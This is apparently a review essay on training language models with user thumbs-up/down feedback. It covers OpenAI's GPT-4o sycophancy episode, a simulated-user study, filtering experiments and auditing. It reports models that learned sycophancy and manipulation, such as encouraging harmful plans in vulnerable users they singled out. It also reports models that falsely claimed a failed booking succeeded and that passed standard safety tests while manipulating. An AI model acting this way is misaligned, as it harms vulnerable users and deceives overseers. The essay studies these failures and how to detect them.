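According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy because it can favour agreeable answers. The company called this an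 early assessment and did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs data.

OpenAI's review process also missed the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had helped to cause it.

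OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the episode, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In the later account, OpenAI added that it would test for sycophancy before release and that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the A/B results were good.

### Training on simulated users

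Months before this update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had studied where such training can lead. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training, and repeated three steps:

1. The current model talks to simulated users, played by another language model.
2. The simulated users rate the conversations, and the especially good and especially bad ones receive a thumbs up or down.
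3. KTO trains the model on these labels.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that the simulated users gave ratings on a 10-point scale. The experiments covered four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
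| Booking a trip | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure about a harmful step, such as trying smoking | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Politics | The question reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Replacing KTO with filtered imitation gave similar results in preliminary tests, which suggests that the labels, rather than the loss, caused the behaviour.

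In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of such users in the therapy conversations. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

The formula for the optimal policy shows why such a small group can be enough. The best answer to each prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt, and the prompt includes whatever the user has revealed so far. If that information identifies users who reward encouragement, the optimal policy treats them differently no matter how rare they are. Their rarity mainly reduces the number of examples the model can learn from.

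The simulation made these users easy to recognise, because their background descriptions included hints that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Real users would give less clear cues. Williams and colleagues also concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. However, Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 real Claude conversations, though vulnerable people do not necessarily reward harmful answers.

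Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety data into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using language models to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. This is predictable, since filtering leaves the manipulation it misses as the best way to get a thumbs up. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

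### Filtering, auditing and limiting user labels

Many developers would reply that these failures came from careless use of user labels. The labels cost little to collect and reflect real needs, and OpenAI still describes them as often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. On this view, developers should filter the labels, audit the resulting model or use them only for suitable attributes.

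The evidence for filtering is mixed. Han and colleagues found that their heart classifier penalised justified refusals. Using a small safety classifier to remove unsafe examples from its training data made little difference, so they relied on a separate safety reward. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that model judges often fail to recognise the better answer when a user has spotted a problem, so filtering with a judge may discard the labels that contain the most new information.

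*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested filters over much longer periods. Small language models worked on simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a filter accepted. The filter was a separate model that read the simulated user's reaction. In an online shopping task, one version counted polite thanks as success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night. A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to models trained on the true outcomes, but they then declined because so few attempts passed the filter. By day 60 they did no better than models that judged their own work.

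No filter of this kind can supply information that the user lacked. In a customer-service task, the customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. The strict filter classified their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. The same problem occurs in Williams and colleagues' booking conversations.

Auditing works better when it uses a measure other than user approval. The expert testers of GPT-4o noticed something the A/B test missed, and the gap between two win rates in Nie and colleagues' twelfth version was a useful warning. But random checks are inefficient when the harm is rare. If severe distortion of reality occurs in 0.076% of conversations, auditors need to read about 3,900 to have a 95% chance of seeing one case. If a model manipulates only a small group of users, auditors should test it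 with users who resemble that group.

The best-supported approach is to limit user labels to what users can judge, such as whether the tone suits them or whether the code they asked for runs. They are poor judges of hidden tool errors, false claims they already believe and harm to other people. Giving their labels a low weight isn't enough, since safety scores in Han and colleagues' experiment fell about as much at a weight of 0.1 as at 0.3.

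A thumbs down can still help developers find answers worth checking, even if it isn't used as the label. Trained judges can label those answers separately for truthfulness, harmlessness and other attributes. They also need to label a random sample of the remaining answers, including those with a thumbs up, because users often approve of answers with failures they cannot see. Nie and colleagues do something similar by having annotators judge conversations sampled from user traffic, but none of these studies compares this approach with training on the clicks themselves.
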